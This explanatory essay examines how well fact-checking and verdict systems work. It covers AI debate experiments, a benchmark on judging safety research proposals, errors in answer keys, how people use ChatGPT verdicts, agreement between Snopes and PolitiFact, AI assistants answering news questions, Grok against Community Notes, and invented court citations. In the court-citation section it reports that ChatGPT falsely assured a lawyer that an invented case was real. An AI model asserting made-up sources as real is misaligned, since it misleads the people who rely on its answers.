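Debate is meant to make a judge more accurate by having two models argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, partly by analogy with interactive proofs. Akbir Khan and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2024. It used questions about short stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Only the debaters could see the story. Each defended one answer and could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in it. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the debate.

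The marked quotations gave the judge evidence that didn't depend on either debater's honesty, much as the verifier in an interactive proof does its own final calculation. But a debate about whether a minister met an ambassador has no complete text to quote from. If both debaters rely on the same false newspaper story, neither is likely to expose it.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks in 2024. Debate beat a format in which a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer. But it clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where everyone had the same information. Debate therefore seems to help mainly by passing evidence to the judge.

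### Judging research proposals

For some questions, no text contains the answer and there is no agreed method for finding it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each prompt went to four researchers, who first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of proposals for which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they treated that researcher's preference as the right answer for each. Scores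 from researchers outside the discussion matched that answer 77% of the time.

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the preferences. The others scored from about 41% upwards, within the range of chance. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and if 19 people did so independently, there would be at least a one in three chance that one of them reached 60%. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which is some evidence that it did more than guess.

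Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt.

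A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements. Without discussion, the researchers' agreement was barely above chance too. One of the benchmark's designers conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The scores also measure agreement with the researchers' preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research.

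### Errors in the answer key

TASTE is an extreme case, but every benchmark depends on someone's labels. If 10% of the labels in an answer key are wrong, a perfect checker scores 90%, and a checker that makes the same mistakes as the annotators scores 100%. Wrong labels also make checkers look more alike. Suppose two checkers answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 95% and 85%, and their errors are independent of the errors in the key. The better one scores 95% × 90% + 5% × 10%, or 86%. The other scores 78%, so a difference of ten points shrinks to eight.

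Real answer keys can be much less accurate than this. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports in their own fields. They hid test claims among the others and altered some of the test claims to contain errors, such as a misattributed citation or reversed cause and effect. The specialists classified only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four-fifths of the hidden claims were unsupported, so at least about half of the specialists' mistakes involved planted errors.

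The specialists did better at settling disputes than at checking claims unaided. Huang and colleagues had AI checkers challenge the existing labels with evidence, then asked the specialists which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. This is a practical way to improve an answer key, but it can find only errors that some checker disputes. If the specialists and the checkers share an error, it will stay in the key and the checkers will be marked correct for repeating it.

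Annotators of shorter claims disagree as well. Usmanova and colleagues had two people relabel a sample of the systems' errors, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.55. The researchers therefore treated differences of less than about five points between systems as noise, and many published improvements are no larger than that.

Even when a test's answer key is correct, a program can outscore fact-checking systems without using any evidence. On the ClimateCheck collection, a simple program that looked only at the words of each claim was right 60% of the time, while both leading systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition scored 40% or less. The program had learned which words tend to appear in claims with each label, which would be little help with claims from another source. One of the leading systems, SANCTUARY, scored 70% on a collection of biomedical claims and 37% on ClimateCheck,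 so its score on either collection would be a poor guide to its score on the other.

Test results also depend on how the developer runs the test. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and, within a few hours, as 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol also changed, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI attributed the changes to fixes that made the numbers its best estimate of the available models' performance. Both versions of the announcement show a large improvement from Sol to Astra, but the second roughly halves Astra's reported rate.

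### How people use automated verdicts

An accurate verdict can still leave people worse informed. In an experiment published in 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed more than 2,000 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it was unsure about most of the true ones and called a few of them false.

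On average, ChatGPT's assessments did not make participants significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by people did improve their judgement. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had labelled them false, and false headlines more when it had labelled them uncertain. The second effect is a problem for any checker that abstains, because some readers apparently take "I do not know" as a sign that a claim might be true.

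Explanations can make wrong verdicts more persuasive. In 2023 Chenglei Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. People without help were right 59% of the time. Those who read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation were right 74% of the time, and those who read passages from Wikipedia were right 73% of the time but took longer. But on claims that ChatGPT explained wrongly, its readers were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help. Showing ChatGPT's arguments for both sides reduced this effect, but was no better overall than showing the passages.

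Both experiments used versions of ChatGPT that are now years old. Current models would make fewer mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily be better at noticing the ones that remain. People who have seen a checker be right many times in a row may examine its next verdict less carefully, and they get less practice at finding errors when errors are rarer. Showing readers passages from the sources at least gives them a chance to disagree with the checker, though reading the passages takes up some of the time the checker was meant to save.

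## Records of fact-checking in use

Outside experiments, checkers work on whatever claims come up, and nobody has an answer key. One way to assess their verdicts is to see whether two checkers agree on the same claim. Agreement matters most among professional fact-checkers, because their verdicts often become the answer keys for automated checkers.

### Agreement among professional fact-checkers

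Snopes and PolitiFact are two of the best-known American fact-checking organisations. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used a program to find claims that both had checked, searching 22,349 articles that the two organisations published between January 2016 and August 2022. Only 749 of Snopes's 11,639 claims (6.4%) had a match at PolitiFact.

The two organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of the 749 claims, about 70%. Lee and colleagues read the other 228 and sorted them by the cause of the difference.

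| Cause | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different rating scales | 98 | Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Scam", which PolitiFact lacks |
| Different focus | 59 | Both found that members of Congress had not raised their own pay by 21% in 2022. Snopes chose "False", but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because their office budgets had grown |
| Similar but different claims | 57 | Snopes checked whether five people died during the 2021 Capitol riot, and PolitiFact checked whether only one did |
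| Different dates, or a real contradiction | 14 | See below for the one contradiction |

The one contradiction, which Poynter (2023) describes, came from the vague word "anyone". Ben Carson, a 2016 Republican presidential candidate, had reportedly called for deporting "anyone" caught in voter fraud and revoking their citizenship. Snopes took the word to mean illegal immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated the claim "Mostly False".

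Snopes and PolitiFact contradicted each other on only one of 749 claims, but this figure treats two verdicts as agreeing whenever a researcher can explain the difference. Automated scoring would count these differences as errors. If PolitiFact's ratings were the answer key, a program that copied every Snopes rating would score only about 70% on these claims. Merging "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False" would raise its score to 74%.

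Smaller studies also found little overlap. Chloe Lim compared 1,178 PolitiFact checks with 325 by the *Washington Post*, all of statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. According to the encyclopedia article *Fact checking*, the two had 77 statements in common, and gave 49 the same rating and 22 a close one. Lim found less agreement on statements rated in the middle of the scale than on obvious truths and falsehoods. In 2015 Morgan Marietta and colleagues reported that fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

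Fact-checking organisations usually choose claims they expect to be able to settle. Thomas Renault and colleagues instead hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts that users of the social network X had asked a chatbot about. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. This is below the 70% agreement rate for Snopes and PolitiFact, although the rating scales may account for part of the gap.

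### AI assistants answering news questions

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of how AI assistants handle the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They took the questions from what audiences had searched for, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible.

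A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They judged each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions the broadcaster had not expressed. An accuracy issue counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams then reviewed every significant issue to check whether the evidence supported it.

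The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Many of the issues behind the 45% figure were claims with a missing source or one that didn't support them. Such claims can still be true, so 45% is not the share of false answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, with little difference between the assistants.

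The rates also varied between broadcasters. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) gives a rate of 53% for the German broadcaster and 37% for the BBC. Differences in the raters' standards or in the broadcasters' own coverage might explain the gap, but language doesn't, because both asked their questions in English. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers.

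The assistants were already improving by then. In an earlier BBC study, 51% of the assistants' answers from December 2024 had a significant issue. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but that figure describes products that are now more than a year old.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions, which they wrote from BBC News stories over two weeks in February 2026. They usually asked each question within a day of the story's publication. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly and GPT-5 85.0%. In a smaller comparison, the best chatbots scored 11 to 13 percentage points lower when they had to answer without a list of options.

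These scores measure whether a chatbot can find one fact in a well-indexed source, which is easier than writing an answer with no misleading statements. The chatbots also did much worse when a question contained a subtle false assumption, like one a user might make after misremembering a story. Models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions fell to between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false assumption 64% of the time.

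For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive political topics. However, some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and in a few cases a chatbot's answer changed from one day to another.

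### Checking posts on X

X has two public systems for checking posts. In Community Notes, volunteers write notes on posts and rate each other's notes. Users can also reply to one and ask Grok, X's chatbot, whether the post is true.

A simple majority vote on notes would favour whichever political side had more raters. Community Notes tries to avoid this by modelling each rating as

rating ≈ *μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note).

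Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*(rater) measures how generous the rater is, and *i*(note) measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The two values of *f* place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints, which the program infers from who agrees with whom.

Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the average rating is 0.5, and the raters are equally generous and are at either +1 or −1 on the scale. If only the raters at +1 find a note helpful, an *f*(note) of 0.5 accounts for all the ratings, so *i*(note) is zero. If both groups find it helpful, *f*(note) is zero and *i*(note) is 0.5. X displays a note only if *i*(note) is high enough.

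The formula therefore detects agreement between people who usually disagree, rather than truth. It can reject a correct note because the two groups disagree about the fact, or accept a false note that both groups believe.

Wack and Warren compared Grok with X's volunteer-written notes on the same posts. They took a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that asked Grok to check something, using phrases such as "is this true". After removing deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, they had 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. By October 2026, volunteers had written notes on 15.6% of these posts, but X displayed a note on only 3.3%.

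Grok was also much faster, with a median delay of 59 seconds. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post. Only 55 of the 968 posts with a displayed note had one before that first request.

Renault and colleagues found that an older version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time on their 188 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with each other only slightly more often, so on these posts Grok-3 was about as close to a fact-checker as another fact-checker was. Because the fact-checkers themselves disagreed so often, the 57.9% can't be read as Grok-3's accuracy.

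Wack and Warren also had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the posts. Where it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Two models that search the same web can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a person who investigated independently. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, which gives readers little help in checking them.

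Grok has sometimes wrongly labelled genuine material as fake. Full Fact reported that Grok dismissed a police video of a crowd at a London rally as footage of a 2020 anti-lockdown protest, and that it misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

Community Notes can't correct the first kind of error, because X never displays notes that confirm a post. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. *Asking Grok* (2026), an analysis of 169,137 exchanges, found that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences, while a displayed note appears beneath the post itself.

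In July 2025 X began a trial that lets AI programs draft notes, though people still decide which ones appear. This could increase the number of notes and shorten the wait for a first draft. But in Wack and Warren's sample, only about a fifth of the posts that had notes written for them displayed one, so faster drafting would leave much of the problem unsolved.

### Obstacles that computing power does not remove

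Some of these errors come from the evidence or the claim, so they would remain even if the checker could decide whether any program halts.

When no available record settles a claim, an assistant should abstain, but the assistants in the EBU and BBC study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation when it should have admitted that nobody knew. In other cases, the evidence exists but the search fails to find it. Suzgun and colleagues attributed more than 70% of chatbots' errors to retrieval. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, and when answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Better search could fix retrieval errors, but it can't help when no record exists.

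Evidence can also arrive after people need an answer. Officials in Myanmar reported 144 deaths on the day of the March 2025 earthquake and more than 3,000 a week later. A checker could revise its answer as the count rose, like a procedure that computes in the limit, but nothing guarantees that a final, correct count will appear. The early reports also stay online. When the broadcasters asked assistants about the death toll two months later, 47% of the answers had significant issues other than sourcing. Three assistants still named Francis as pope after he died, and one of them also gave the date of his death.

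Community Notes are delayed because every note has to wait for raters, and some also have to wait for evidence.

A claim may also be too vague to be true or false. The answer to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" depends on what counts as a dictator, and no further fact about Hungary's government would settle that. On this question, 40% of answers had significant issues other than sourcing, compared with 9% when the question was how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Other claims only lack a detail. Full Fact found that chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, when the right answer depended on where the user lived. A checker can deal with both problems by stating which meaning or place its verdict assumes, but a single label of "true" or "false" leaves that information out.

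A post can also be true but misleading. Among the displayed critical notes on posts Grok had rated true, 37% concerned framing, context, outdated information or minor details and did not dispute the central claim, so Grok's rating and the note could both be correct.

Several sources may repeat a single report. Suppose a news outlet is nine times as likely to print a story if it is true as if it is false. If five outlets investigate independently and all print the story, the odds that it is true increase by a factor of 9⁵, or 59,049. If four of them just copy the fifth, the odds increase by a factor of only nine. A checker that counts pages can't distinguish the two cases without finding out where each outlet got the story.

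The EBU and BBC study contains several chains of second-hand attribution. Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Wikipedia, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as saying "stupid trade war", but he had called the tariffs "a very stupid thing to do". Several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and the journalist who rated the answer thought the error probably came from them. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists wrongly attributed syndicated stories as a separate type of error. Professional fact-checkers are not fully independent of each other either, since they sometimes cite each other's work when an old claim reappears, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*.

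### Invented citations in court filings

People sometimes miss falsehoods that anyone could check in minutes. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. The resulting filing cited six court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it replied that the case was real and appeared in legal databases. Avianca's lawyers looked for the cases, couldn't find them and told the court. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

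Whether a court issued a particular decision is a definite question, and the evidence in this case was available, up to date and independent of ChatGPT. Schwartz's check failed because he put the question to the program that had invented the case, which is the circular reasoning Sextus described. Searching a legal database would have avoided this, but a lawyer would still have to read a real decision to find out whether it supports the point for which it is cited.

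Twelve percent of the assistants' answers that contained direct quotations had significant issues with those quotations. Perplexity, for example, gave two quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham that did not appear in its cited sources. A program can compare a quotation with its source word for word, but only if someone runs it.

Several people in a court case could catch a citation to an invented decision, but sometimes all of them miss it. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because it relied on two decisions that appeared not to exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. In October 2025 two US federal judges acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to draft rulings that the judges later withdrew or replaced because of errors.

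The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It had several hundred entries by the end of 2025, which shows that the problem is common enough to matter. The database omits invented cases that nobody looked up, and a growing number of entries could mean that lawyers are making more errors, that opponents are checking more carefully, or both.

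### Falsehoods that nobody noticed

The share of false claims in fact-checking records depends on who chose the claims. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of the verdicts in a collection of checks by 39 professional organisations were "true". Grok, which checks whatever people ask about, rated 51.4% of posts true when it gave a verdict of true or false, but people rarely ask it about false posts that they believe. Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation that answers readers' questions, rated 73.7% of the claims it checked "true". None of these figures estimates the base rate of false claims among posts in general, which a developer would need to predict how many of a checker's warnings will be justified.

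Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they can't all see, and they estimate the total by comparing two searches. The same method works for errors in a book. Suppose one proofreader finds 60 errors, another finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second has then found half of the first one's errors. If the second also found half of all the errors, the book has about 100. Together the proofreaders found 80, so about 20 remain.

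The same calculation, applied to the overlap between Snopes and PolitiFact, gives about 166,000 claims that either might have checked. But it assumes that the two choose claims independently and that every claim is equally likely to be chosen. Both organisations are drawn to famous claims, which makes the estimate too low, but they also cover different subjects, which makes it too high. The calculation also can't count falsehoods that no one has reason to doubt, because these have almost no chance of reaching either organisation.

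The EBU and BBC study avoids part of this problem because the journalists assessed answers to a fixed list of questions instead of waiting for complaints. They could still miss errors, particularly since some reported that checking a single answer properly could take hours. Researchers can measure how much reviewers miss by planting known errors among the claims, as Huang and colleagues did when they tested specialists on research reports. But reviewers may be better or worse at finding errors that nobody thought to plant.
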